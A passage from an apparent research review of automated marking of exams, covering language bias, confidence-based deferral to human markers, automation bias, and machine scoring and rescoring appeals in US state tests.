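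TOEFL measures command of English, so even a clear bias in marking it would not show that a model marks science answers unfairly. A better test would be to rewrite correct science answers with the phrasing of second-language writers or dialect speakers and check whether the marks change. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, discussed earlier, comes closest to this test. It found that changes of style affected marks mostly in essays, not in mathematics or programming.

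There is less evidence on dialect. The paper on the Bangla system warns that automatic marking could amplify bias against dialect but does not test for it. None of the studies above compares a correct answer in dialect with the same answer in the standard language. A dialect speaker might lose marks because the model misunderstands a word, or because it understands the answer but penalises the style. A glossary might fix the first problem, while the second requires changes to the prompt or the training.

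### Possible remedies

Translating answers into English before marking would let a model work in the language it usually handles best. *The Language Blind Spot* cites evidence that models often recall less common facts only in English, so translation might help when marking requires subject knowledge. But translation software, like handwriting-recognition software, might supply a missing word such as "partially" and gain the student a mark. Translation also removes the errors that a language exam is meant to measure. None of the marking studies above compares results with and without translation.

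The evidence for writing the rubric in the answer's language is indirect. In Sunkavalli's audit of Portuguese essays, rewording the rubric had less effect when the rubric was in Portuguese. However, Zhou and colleagues gave their prompted models instructions in each reply's language, and the ratings still differed between languages. Their reward models, which had no rubric, showed a similar pattern, so the language of the rubric can't be the only cause.

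An exam board could have people mark a sample of answers in each language and adjust the model's marks for each language separately. Answers that mix languages would fit neither language's correction. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English text, language-detection software labelled 44% of the mixed texts as English. Because the pass mark for English was lower, the overall pass rate rose from 50% to 75%. A board usually knows which language a candidate should be writing in, but it would still need to test mixed answers separately.

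**Training on local scripts** has the most evidence behind it, from the German and Brazilian studies and, less convincingly, the Bangla one. Using a model built for the local language may achieve less. Barbosa and Mauá compared Sabiá-3, a model specialised in Portuguese, with multilingual models given the same kind of prompt, and found that it did better only on the criterion for formal written Portuguese.

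Software built for a particular language can also help mark the parts of an essay that depend most on that language. Karjus and colleagues trained simple statistical models on human marks, using features such as the number of corrections made by Estonian spelling and grammar tools. These models were clearly more accurate than the language models on punctuation, spelling and formatting, partly because they could give fractional marks, which were closer to the average of two human marks. An exam board could use such tools for the language criteria and a general model for the content.

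According to research by Guo and colleagues, cited in *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), large training sets could reduce bias in automatic marking against students learning English, but small ones could distort these students' marks. An exam board that trains a model on only a few hundred marked scripts may therefore improve average accuracy while making marks less fair to students who write differently from most.

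## Trials of human review and deferral

No machine in the tests above marked every answer well, but an exam board could still use one by keeping its marks where they are probably right and passing the other answers to people. This is called deferral, and the share of answers for which the board keeps the machine's mark is called coverage. Deferral depends on a signal that separates doubtful marks from sound ones. It fails on confident errors, which are wrong marks that the signal doesn't flag as doubtful.

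### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 candidates answer the potato question and a model marks each answer five times. The board uses the most common mark, and its confidence signal is the number of runs that gave that mark. These figures are invented:

| Runs that agree | Answers | Wrong marks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 700 | 35 |
| Four | 150 | 30 |
| Three or fewer | 150 | 60 |

The board then sets a threshold and sends every answer below it to a human marker, who takes a minute over each.

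| Rule for accepting the machine's mark | Coverage | Wrong marks accepted | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 125 | None |
| At least four runs agree | 85% | 65 | 2.5 hours |
| All five runs agree | 70% | 35 | 5 hours |
| Accept nothing | 0% | 0 | 16.7 hours |

The strictest useful rule catches 90 of the 125 errors in less than a third of the time that full human marking would take. Much of that time is wasted, since 210 of the 300 answers sent to people already had the right mark. The 35 errors on which all five runs agreed are a bigger problem, because no threshold can catch them without rejecting every mark.

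If human reviewers mismark 5% of their 300 answers, 50 students end up with a wrong mark. The reviewers' error rate may be higher than that, because people also tend to disagree about the answers that models get wrong. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which compared four models with human raters on French essays, the raters agreed exactly 78% of the time on essays that all four models placed at the right level, but 63% of the time on essays that all four got wrong.

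### Confidence signals

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence, but in the psychology study this did not predict the size of the errors.

Token probabilities also need only one run. If two marks are almost equally likely, the board has a good reason to check the answer. But many commercial services hide these probabilities. And if the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning has often settled the mark before the model writes it, so the probability may be close to 100% even when a second run would produce a different mark.

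Agreement between runs works with any model, at the cost of running it several times. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared 14 ways of measuring it. They had 14 models mark answers in essay writing, science and mathematics teaching five times each. The simplest measures use only the marks, such as the share of runs that gave the most common one. Entropy also takes account of how the other runs are spread:

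entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular mark, and the sum covers every mark that appeared. If five runs give 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the entropy is 0.67. If they give 3, 3, 3, 2 and 4, it is 0.95, although three runs agree in both cases.

More elaborate measures, which compare the reasons the model wrote for each mark, were worse at separating right marks from wrong ones. Entropy had the best average rank, 4.7 out of 14, followed by the share of runs that agreed, at 4.8. The measures based on written reasons averaged between 7.0 and 10.0. One likely explanation is that the reasons for right and wrong marks use much the same words, because both discuss the same question.

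The ranking of the measures varied more between questions than between models or prompts, so a board would need to test its chosen measure on its own questions. Average ranks also compare the measures only with each other, so they don't show how many errors even the best one would leave.

A board can also check whether different models agree, since they may not make the same errors. However, the three models in the psychology study often erred in the same direction, so agreement between models may not mean a mark is correct.

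### How many errors remain

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B mark each short science answer ten times and accepted a mark only if enough runs agreed. Netresearch, a software company, reports much better figures in its blog post *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*. Its own research team studied 1,056 answers to nine questions about Git, a tool for tracking changes to computer code. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

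| Study and task | Rule | Coverage | Agreement with human marks, among accepted answers | Wrong marks accepted per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, two categories | Loosest threshold | 98.2% | 77.4% | 222 |
| Deng and colleagues, two categories | All ten runs agree | 85.6% | 81.1% | 162 |
| Deng and colleagues, five categories | Loosest threshold | 92.8% | 59.3% | 378 |
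| Deng and colleagues, five categories | All ten runs agree | 54.0% | 64.1% | 194 |
| Netresearch | High confidence only | 80.0% | 94.0% | 48 |
| Netresearch | All eight models agree | 61.0% | 97.8% | 13 |

Qwen's agreement with itself was a poor indicator of whether its marks were right. Even when all ten runs agreed on whether an answer was correct, they were wrong about 19% of the time. The strictest threshold sent 126 more answers per 1,000 to human reviewers than the loosest did, and about half of those additional answers already had the right mark.

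The eight models did far better, perhaps because questions about Git have clearer answers, or because different models make more varied mistakes than one model does on repeated runs. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell. Netresearch gives no figure for agreement before deferral, so it is unclear how much deferral improved it. Rewording the prompt shifted the balance between wrongful passes and wrongful fails, and the company recommends checking again after every such change.

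### Effects on grades and marking time

*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) examined how marking errors affected students' grades. The study used 46 students' answers to 130 questions from a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. Three small OpenAI models marked each answer 20 times, and the system flagged an answer for human marking if fewer than 14 of the 20 runs agreed. Three or four people also marked every answer, and their most common mark counted as correct.

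The researchers chose the threshold on the first assignment and tested it on the other four. They later repeated the test with larger models and fewer runs. The "human range" below extends from the lowest to the highest grade that the human marks would have given a student, on the Dutch ten-point scale.

| System | Grades in the human range, no review | Grades in the human range, after review | Largest remaining error, in grade points | Human marking time saved |
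|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b alone | 33–76% | 52–80% | 1.4 | 78–87% |
| Three small OpenAI models | 26–56% | 85–91% | 0.4 | 26–58% |
| GPT-5 alone | 78% | 87% | 0.5 | about 93% |
| GPT-5, Codestral and Llama 3.3 | 24% | 96% | 0.3 | about 40% |

The first two rows give ranges across the four assignments, and the last two use the overall course grade.

When a single model marked an answer wrongly, it often did so in nearly every run, so the system left many of these errors unflagged. Disagreement between models revealed more of them. Codestral and Llama were poor markers, and adding them to GPT-5 made the grades much worse when nobody reviewed them, but their disagreements helped identify answers that needed review. With this approach, people had to do about 60% of the marking.

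Part of that 96% results from the study's method. For each flagged answer, the researchers replaced the machine's mark with one that a randomly chosen human marker had already given, rather than having someone re-mark the answer. The same markers' marks also defined the range, so flagging more answers must bring a system's grades closer to it, whether or not the system flags the right ones. A stricter test would compare the system with one that flags the same number of answers at random.

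The threshold may also not suit an exam. The researchers picked it using the F1 score, which gives a missed error the same weight as an unnecessary check, but in a final exam a missed error is surely worse.

Korthals and colleagues tried to make the runs more varied by shuffling the rubric, asking the models to be strict or lenient, and translating the prompt. None of this improved accuracy, and translation reduced it. Rewriting an unclear rubric helped more. One rule told markers to deduct the point if a student did not "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0, and marked 45% of the answers to that question wrongly. With a clearer rule, other models marked 14% wrongly. The change of model may explain some of that difference, but a clear rubric can prevent errors that human reviewers would otherwise have to catch.

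### Accepting only high marks

In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) used the AI's mark itself to decide whether to trust it. OpenAI's o4-mini marked scanned exam pages from 296 students at ETH Zurich, a total of 13,616 question parts. The researchers accepted a mark only if it was at least a set share of the points available, because earlier work had suggested that models more often mark right answers wrong than wrong answers right. They compared the accepted marks with the teaching assistant's.

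| Minimum share of the points | Coverage | Accepted marks that were too low | Accepted marks that were too high | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24% | 14% | −0.08 |
| 50% | 47% | 11% | 25% | +0.08 |
| 70% | 33% | 4% | 23% | +0.12 |
| 100% | 27% | 0% | 20% | +0.12 |

The zero in the last row follows from the rule, since full marks can't be too low. One in five of those full marks was too high. In one case, o4-mini gave full marks for a chemical equation with the wrong electric charges.

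Students seldom complain about marks they didn't earn, so appeals are unlikely to uncover such errors. The rule also treats strong and weak students differently. Most of the machine's marks for strong students stand, and these are slightly generous on average, while people mark more of the weak students' work. If grades depend on rank, that generosity puts other students at a disadvantage.

A second filter used a statistical model to predict each student's score on each part from the student's ability and the part's difficulty. It accepted the machine's mark if the mark was within half the available points of the prediction. The filter accepted 85% of the marks and brought students' totals closer to the human totals, but the share of marks that exactly matched the teaching assistant's stayed at 64%. Because it flags only marks far from the prediction, it would probably flag an undeserved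 zero for a strong student but accept one for a weak student.

The simplest filter was to have people mark drawings and graphs. The machine's mark exactly matched the human mark on 80% of long written answers, 56% of drawings and 33% of graphs. An exam board can apply this rule before the exam, without a confidence signal.

Teaching assistants' marking cost about $2,250 for these students. Having the model do half the work would reduce this to about $1,225, including $100 for the model. Scanning the scripts cost another $1,400 because senior staff did it. At that price, a department that doesn't already scan its exams would save nothing.

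### A strict pass mark

Confident errors do the most harm when a pass depends on a near-perfect mark. In *ExamQ-Gen*, Anghel, Pecheanu and colleagues (2026) tested this with an applied informatics course at a Romanian university, where an answer needed at least 9 out of 10 to pass. The instructor wrote 80 questions, and a language model wrote another 70 from the course notes. Two small language models answered the questions in place of students. A third, Qwen2.5-7B, and the instructor both marked the answers.

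Of the answers that deserved to pass, Qwen failed 16% on the instructor's questions and 83% on the machine-written ones. It passed only about 3% of the answers that deserved to fail. In the worst case, the instructor gave full marks to 54 answers by one "student", and Qwen failed 50 of them.

The cause is unclear. A language model wrote the reference solutions for the machine-written questions, and nobody filtered them, so some may have been poor guides for marking. The marking model was small and the students weren't human, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a real exam with a stronger model. But the study shows how badly deferral could fail. Qwen marked with its randomness setting at zero, so repeated runs would probably have given the same wrong marks, and their agreement would have looked like confidence.

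### The Brussels trial

In all these studies, researchers worked out afterwards what human review would have done. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) tried human review in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, as reported in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*. Students took six ten-minute tests, each with two handwritten questions. Together the tests could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20, so a wrong mark could have little effect on a student's final grade.

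Students wrote in printed answer boxes and filled in bubbles for their student numbers. Staff scanned the sheets, and software cut out each answer box so that the model received no names or student numbers. Staff checked the student numbers by hand because the software sometimes misread faint bubbles.

GPT-5.1 then marked each answer five times, using the question, a worked solution and a detailed marking key that usually gave two or three points out of ten for each step. The software took the highest of the five marks as the provisional mark, so that an unusually harsh run couldn't lower a student's mark. But marks of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 9 would give a provisional 9. The researchers found that the median, 4 in this example, generally agreed slightly better with human marks.

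The software also flagged answers on which the five marks differed a lot. The researchers found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from real errors, so they had a person review every answer. The reviewer saw the student's work, the five marks, any flag, the provisional mark and the model's reasons, then accepted or changed the mark.

Six experienced markers each marked sets of 30 answers to two questions, with and without the machine's help, in varying order. Help cut marking time by 23% on average (95% interval 1% to 41%), though the paper's introduction gives the saving as 16%. Based on the published times, markers took about 32 seconds per answer without help in both rounds. With help, they took about 32 seconds in the first round and 20 in the second, so the saving appeared only with practice. These times exclude scanning and writing the marking keys, which needed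 repeated revision.

In about 3% of comparisons between a person and GPT-5.1, the gap was larger than any between two people. The researchers conclude that human review limited the effect of the model's errors, but they don't report how many errors reviewers corrected or missed. The trial is therefore much better evidence about speed than about safety.

Some of the errors came from the marking key. An early key gave four points for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one unrelated to the problem. All five runs used the same key, so they could easily repeat the same mistake. On another question, agreement between one marker and GPT-5.1 was only 0.50 QWK, but both human markers had applied an extra step that the key didn't mention.

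### Automation bias

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It could develop because careful checking rarely changes a mark. If 97 marks in every 100 are right, a reviewer who approves everything will look nearly as accurate as one who checks carefully, and will work much faster. A related effect is anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own judgement towards it. A reviewer who would have given an answer four points might give it six after seeing an eight.

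The Brussels data fit this pattern. When markers could not see GPT-5.1's marks, theirs typically differed from the model's by one point, about as much as they differed from each other's. When markers could see the model's marks, the typical gap shrank, but the average gap stayed about the same because a few large disagreements remained. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues call this consistent with anchoring, which they regard as partly beneficial because it made marking more uniform.

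Whether closer agreement with the machine is a benefit depends on why the marks moved. Several markers said that the key and the model's reasons made them more consistent, and a reviewer who checks the key and notices a step they had forgotten has marked better. But a reviewer who defers to the machine's mark will also agree with it more, including when it is wrong. The faster marking in the second round is also ambiguous, since practice and less careful checking would both save time.

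An experiment could separate these explanations by planting answers with deliberately wrong machine marks. Some reviewers would see the machine's mark before marking the answer, and others only after giving their own mark. The difference in how many planted errors each group let through would measure the bias. An exam board could do this with the seeds it already uses to check examiners.

The same issue affects deferral. In the simulation by Korthals and colleagues, the human marks came from people who had not seen the machine's marks. An exam board that shows its markers the machine's doubtful mark with each deferred answer may get worse results than the simulation did.

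### Catching confident errors

Blind second marking, in which a person marks the answer without seeing the machine's mark, is the most dependable way to catch errors the machine makes with high confidence. It misses only errors that the person also makes. But it saves no marking time if people do it for every answer, so it makes most sense where the machine replaces the second of two human markers.

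**A blind random sample** takes much less work. In the worked example, 35 of the 700 accepted marks were wrong. If people re-marked 100 of the 700 at random, they would find about five errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. This would correct only a few students' marks, but the sample's main use is to estimate the error rate so that the board can decide whether to trust the remaining marks. Five errors in 100 would put the rate between about 2% and 11%. The sample has to come from the accepted answers because the deferred ones contain no information about confident errors.

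**Review near grade boundaries** focuses human time on the scripts where an error is most likely to change the result. In the earlier example of a pass mark of 60, a student who deserves 63 has a 27% chance of failing. That chance falls to about 5% if people correctly re-mark every script with a machine total of at least 55 but below 60, without seeing the machine's marks. Re-marking only these scripts would correct only the errors that hurt students, so the board should also re-mark scripts just above the boundary.

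Boundary review relies on most errors being small, which wasn't true of the machine-written questions in *ExamQ-Gen*. The published figures imply that at least 42 of the 50 perfect answers that Qwen failed got seven marks or fewer. Checking every answer with an eight, one mark below the pass mark, would have corrected at most eight of the 50 fails. Those 50 were among only 70 answers, so a person who blindly re-marked five of the 70 at random would almost certainly have found at least one wrongful fail.

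## Machine marking in US state tests

Several US states use machines to mark tests that count towards school ratings or graduation. Their engines mostly learn from answers that people have marked, often to the same question. The agreement figures from these states are therefore poor evidence about a general model that marks from a rubric in a prompt. A trained engine also avoids some of the failures described earlier, such as returning prose where a program expects a number. But any marking system needs rules about which answers people check and a way for students to challenge a mark, and the state records are useful evidence about both.

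### Hybrid scoring in Texas

Texas students take the STAAR tests from third grade through high school. The state redesigned the tests in 2023 and now asks six to seven times as many open-ended questions. In April 2024, The Texas Tribune reported that machine marking would save $15 million to $20 million a year. The Texas Education Agency hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

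The Texas Education Agency first used an automatic marking engine on a limited scale in December 2023, under a system it calls hybrid scoring. According to its *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine marks every answer on the English-language tests, and at least 25% of answers then go to trained human markers, whose marks override the engine's. People mark all the answers on the Spanish-language tests.

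In spring 2024, an answer to a reading and writing question went to a person for one of three reasons:

- The system had picked it at random. About 10% of answers went to people this way, as a check on the engine.
- It looked unusual, for example because it used many words that were absent from the training answers.
- The engine's confidence in its mark was in the lowest 10%. This confidence comes from a separate statistical model, trained to predict whether the engine's mark will match a person's.

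The human markers did not see the engine's marks, which avoids the anchoring that may have affected the Brussels trial.

Some answers got zero without a human check. They included blank answers, answers mostly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays in which at least 80% of the text matched the reading passage or the instructions. About 10% of all essays and 16% of third-grade essays got zero this way.

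The agency also retrained the engine soon after the test on human marks for some of that spring's randomly chosen answers, then had it mark every answer again. Retraining helps the engine follow the standard human markers apply that year, even if that standard is too harsh.

### How well the Texas engine agreed with people

The Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers to 24 questions. Cambium, which makes the marking engine, carried out the analysis. People marked 28.2% of the answers, and the engine alone marked the rest.

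| Answers | Two people gave the same mark | QWK between two people | Engine and final human mark were the same | QWK between engine and final human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, random sample | 84.8% | 0.82 | 87.1% | 0.86 |
| Short answers, low confidence | 78.9% | 0.69 | 72.5% | 0.61 |
| Essays, ideas (out of 6), random sample | – | – | 49–59% | 0.86–0.92 |
| Essays, ideas (out of 6), low confidence | – | – | 33–50% | 0.51–0.76 |
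| Essays, language (out of 4), random sample | – | – | 54–61% | 0.81–0.88 |
| Essays, language (out of 4), low confidence | – | – | 27–44% | 0.38–0.67 |

The short-answer figures are averages over 16 questions, and the essay figures are ranges over eight questions. Each essay mark is the sum of two readers' marks, so the report has no comparable figure for agreement between human readers.

The engine agreed with human markers on short answers slightly more often than the markers agreed with each other. This may be partly because an expert had settled some of the markers' disagreements before the comparison with the engine.

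The confidence signal worked, in that engine and human marks matched much less often on the answers it flagged. People were therefore marking many of the answers the engine handled worst. If flagged answers were as common in the random sample as elsewhere, the engine's mark would match a person's on about 90% of the short answers it marked alone. The other 10% would be confident errors and ordinary disagreements that the signal missed.

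The engine's QWK for ideas in essays was around 0.9, well above the usual threshold of 0.70, yet its marks differed from the human readers' on 41% to 51% of essays. Most differences were small, but marks for ideas differed by at least two points on about 10% of essays.

The random sample includes some of the answers Cambium used to retrain the engine, which could make agreement look too high. Agreement on short answers was just as high in a set that Cambium had kept out of training. But two people had already agreed on the mark for most of the answers in that set, so those answers were probably easier to mark than average.

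Cambium also compared results for boys and girls, three racial or ethnic groups, poorer students and students still learning English. Almost every question met its criteria for every group, but Cambium allowed the engine's average mark for each group to differ from human markers' by 0.15 standard deviations, instead of the usual subgroup limit of 0.10. On one third-grade reading question, the difference exceeded 0.10 for all seven groups. The engine gave every group higher marks than people did, by a similar amount, so it was too lenient on that question but did not clearly favour any group.

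### The rise in zeros

More students got zero on open-ended questions in December 2023, when Texas introduced the engine, and some school districts blamed it. The agency replied that most students who take the tests in December are retaking them after a low score. It also pointed to the new rubric. In December 2022 only a blank answer could get zero, but after the redesign an answer with no coherent structure or evidence could too.

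Retakers can explain why December results are worse than spring results. But most December candidates are retaking the test in any year, so retakers are a weaker explanation for a rise from one December to the next, unless the mix of students changed. They also don't explain the results in the Lewisville district, where some high school students take the test for the first time in December. The district's superintendent, Lori Rapp, reported a "drastic increase" in zeros and told The Texas Tribune that the district couldn't tell whether the question or the engine was responsible. The new rubric could explain both the rise between Decembers and the one in Lewisville.

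The spring 2024 data give the agency only indirect support. In the random sample, people gave zero for ideas more often than the engine did on all eight essay prompts. The gap was largest in fifth grade, where people gave zero to 47% of essays and the engine to 38%. But these figures cover a later test and leave out the essays that got zero automatically. People would surely have given zero to a blank page, but they might have found some original writing in an essay that was 80% copied. A more direct test would be to have people mark a sample of the December zeros blind.

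### Rescoring requests

A parent or school district in Texas can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. The state charges $50 if the mark stays the same and nothing if it rises, and it never lowers a mark. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the Dallas district requested rescoring of 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher marks. The year before, marks rose on about 43% of more than 4,600 answers. Statewide, marks changed on about 28% of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted for rescoring by late July 2025.

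At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English.

Requests nearly tripled in 2026, as Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported for The Texas Tribune. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) relays the Tribune's figures:

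| Spring | Rescoring requests in reading |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

The 2024 figure is lower than the one Dallas alone reported that year, so the two must cover different things, perhaps different subjects or test dates. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, about 21% of the number requested.

A group of districts sued the state's education commissioner in 2024, partly over machine marking, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

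Many marks would rise on re-marking even if no machine were involved. In the spring 2024 random sample, two people who read the same essay gave different marks for ideas on 31% to 40% of essays, and neither reader was harsher on average. If another person re-marked essays chosen at random, the mark for ideas would therefore rise on about 16% to 20% of them. Districts send the answers whose marks look too low, so a larger share of those should rise. The statewide figures of 28% and 21% are not far above what ordinary human disagreement could produce, although the comparison is rough because some requests may concern short answers.

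Ordinary disagreement between the engine and human readers doesn't easily explain the third-grade results. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and scores rose on 85%, nearly 40% by at least four points out of ten. Careful selection by the district could explain why so many scores rose, but it can't create gaps that large. On the 2024 third-grade essay, the engine and human readers differed by two or more points on only about 7% of essays for ideas and about 8% for language. Scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted statewide in 2025, so the problem wasn't confined to Dallas.

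The agency told another district, Alpine, that such changes reflect "the inherent variability in evaluating writing" and not automated scoring itself. That is a reasonable explanation for a one-point change but a poor one for a four-point change. The automatic zeros may explain the larger changes, because a rule that wrongly rejected an essay would produce an error of this size. Testing this guess would require the original marks and the reason for each.

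In the 2026 figures, the engine had given the first mark to 58% of the answers whose scores rose, and people had given it to 42%. But the engine marks far more answers overall. If people mark 25% to 28% of all answers, a human mark was about twice as likely as an engine mark to be challenged and raised. This doesn't show that people mark worse, because the system sends them the borderline answers, on which two human markers also disagree more often.

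The share of requests that led to a higher score fell between 2025 and 2026 as the number of requests rose. One likely reason is that districts sent their most suspicious cases first and less suspicious ones later. The rise in requests is therefore weak evidence that marking has become worse. It may only mean that more districts have learned that an appeal can raise a score.

The fee also affects whose errors get corrected. The principal of the Dallas high school doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on a second opinion. Their children benefited because the district risked the fee instead. In a district that doesn't appeal, a student with the same wrong mark would keep it.

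### Automatic rescoring and the September 2026 ratings

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored students' essays when their test total is within one point of the next performance level, according to a Texas Education Agency (2026) bulletin to districts. This is a form of the boundary review described earlier, and it helps students whose families would never appeal. But it can miss large errors because it covers only students just below a boundary. A third-grader whose essay mark was four points too low could easily be more than one point from the next level.

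In September 2026, rescoring improved the state ratings of nine Texas schools and five districts. The Texas Tribune reported that the engine had marked none of the answers involved, so these changes are not evidence against it. They were "text entry" answers, in which a student types a word, number or short phrase. Software checks such answers against fixed rules, and each year experts review the ones that don't fit. For example, they may decide to accept "ferst" for "first".

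About 27,200 students gained credit from this review, roughly twice the number of reading scores that rose after rescoring requests that year. This is probably mainly because the agency reviewed more than 1.6 million tests instead of waiting for complaints. Even the simplest kind of automatic marking can produce thousands of marks that experts want to change.

### The Massachusetts fault

Massachusetts tested its engine before using it, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). The state first had the engine re-mark answers to one essay question from 2017, after students had received their results. It then tried the engine on nearly 400,000 answers to an essay question from each of grades 3 to 8 and one short-answer question. The engine met the state's criteria on nearly every measure.

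Massachusetts now uses machine marking only for essays in the MCAS, its annual school tests. According to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, a scoring engine gives the first mark in grades 3 to 8, and people re-mark 10% of the essays. In grade 10, a person and the engine both mark every essay.

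In summer 2025, the department sent preliminary results to school districts and gave them time to report errors. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' marks didn't fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, re-marked three essays. Two of the original marks were off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

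After the district's report reached the department, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays marked again. The department also rechecked the distribution of marks in randomly selected batches of essays. It said it had resolved the problem by early August. The public learned of the fault later, first from the television station NBC10 and then from Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, published in September.

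About 1,400 of 750,000 essays (roughly one in 540) across 145 districts received wrong marks. The department described this as an average of one or two students per affected district, but the totals give an average of nearly ten essays per district. The department may have been counting something else, such as students whose overall result changed.

The department's only public explanation was a temporary "technical issue". The engine may have misjudged the essays, but it is equally possible that other software lost the text or recorded a failed attempt as zero. A zero for an essay worth six points looks more like a processing failure than harsh marking, though one essay is weak evidence. The published facts neither confirm nor rule out the headlines' claim that AI was to blame.

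The pilots could not have prevented a processing failure that arose years later, but it is surprising that the 10% human check didn't catch it. If the fault and the check both affected essays at random, people would have re-marked about 140 of the faulty essays. Either the fault happened after those checks or nobody acted on the differences. Reporting only average agreement would have hidden these differences, because 140 bad marks among 75,000 would barely change the average. Flagging every large gap between the machine's mark and the person's would have been more useful, whatever the sample size.

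### New Jersey and New Hampshire

New Jersey introduced new state tests in spring 2026 and planned to have Cambium's engine mark most of the writing. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* describes the plan. Cambium would train the engine on human marks for practice tests that students took the previous autumn. People would mark answers that the engine flagged as unusual or borderline, and Cambium assumed they would mark about 25% of all answers. State officials stressed that the engine isn't generative AI of the kind used in ChatGPT.

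The president of the state's largest teachers' union, Steve Beatty, objected that a student might fail because of an error found only later. The union opposes high-stakes tests altogether, but if they continue, it wants trained educators to mark them. Beatty also argued that a person should re-mark the writing of any student who fails the machine-marked sections, whereas the Texas rule covers only students close to a boundary. Another campaigner, Julie Borst, worried that the engine would give lower marks to students with an unusual style.

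The plan would have increased human marking. In 2025, an automated system alone marked about 90% of essays on New Jersey's state tests. Around 2016, a person marked every essay with a machine as second marker, and another person marked it if the two disagreed widely. Borst said many parents did not know that machines marked essays at all.

| State and test | Share of machine-marked answers that people also marked |
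|---|---|
| Texas, reading and writing, spring 2024 | 28% |
| Massachusetts, essays in grades 3 to 8 | 10% |
| Massachusetts, essays in grade 10 | 100% |
| New Jersey, essays, 2025 | About 10% |
| New Jersey, essays and short answers, 2026 plan | About 25% |
| New Hampshire, essays, most years | 15–25% |

Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a firm that advises states on testing, was comfortable with machines marking about 80% of the writing. But the right share depends on whether people see a random sample or the answers that are hardest for the engine to mark.

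The New Jersey figure of 25% was a forecast, and the actual share would depend on how many answers the engine flagged. The New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026) says that students' results came out in August and September 2026, after the state set new pass marks. The tests, pass marks and engine's training were all new, so a change in results from 2025 could not by itself show whether the engine was harsher or more lenient than the old one.

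New Hampshire stopped using machine marks for its essays in 2024 because it had written new essay questions, and Cambium had no marked answers to train its engine on (Gibson, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*). People marked all the essays that year, and their marks would train the engine for later years. English exam boards would face the same problem with every new paper.

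### Errors that nobody reports

Appeals can uncover marks that seem too low, but they reveal almost nothing about marks that are too high. Parents in Texas have no reason to pay $50 to correct a mark in their child's favor, and the state wouldn't lower it anyway. On the third-grade reading question that the Texas engine marked leniently, it gave an average of 0.91 points out of two, while people gave 0.81.

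Appeals also miss most of the essays that the engine marks lower than a human reader would. In spring 2024, the engine alone judged about two million Texas essays, not counting those that got automatic zeros. Based on the random sample, and after allowing for the low-confidence essays that went to people, a human reader's mark for ideas would have differed from the engine's by two or more points on roughly 7% or 8% of them. If the human mark would have been higher in half of those cases, tens of thousands of essays would have gained at least two points. Even in 2026, with far more requests, the state raised only about 13,300 reading scores. Not all of these disagreements are machine errors, but the number of successful appeals doesn't show how many errors the engine made.

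The Massachusetts fault was discovered because a teacher knew the students' writing and could see that a zero was absurd. If the same fault had turned sixes into fours, the teacher might have blamed a strict marker. A state may have few reported errors because its engine is accurate or because few people compare marks with essays.

Texas's random sample is better evidence than its appeals because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining, and it can reveal marks that are too high as well as too low. It can still miss a fault that is rare or that starts after the human check. If teachers receive the essays along with the marks, they may also notice a mark that makes no sense for a particular student.

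## School pilots and surveys of students and staff

Much of the published evidence on AI marking in ordinary schools comes from the organisations that build or sell it. They have far more scripts than most researchers, but they also have an incentive to report good results. The British company No More Marking has published the most, though its AI compares scripts with each other instead of marking them.

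### Comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two scripts and picks the better one, without giving either a mark. Judges make many such choices, and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. The usual model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b

where P is the chance that a judge prefers script A to script B, and a and b are the scripts' positions on the scale. If judges prefer A 73% of the time, A is about one unit above B. Two scripts can get positions even if nobody compared them directly, because judges compared each of them with others.

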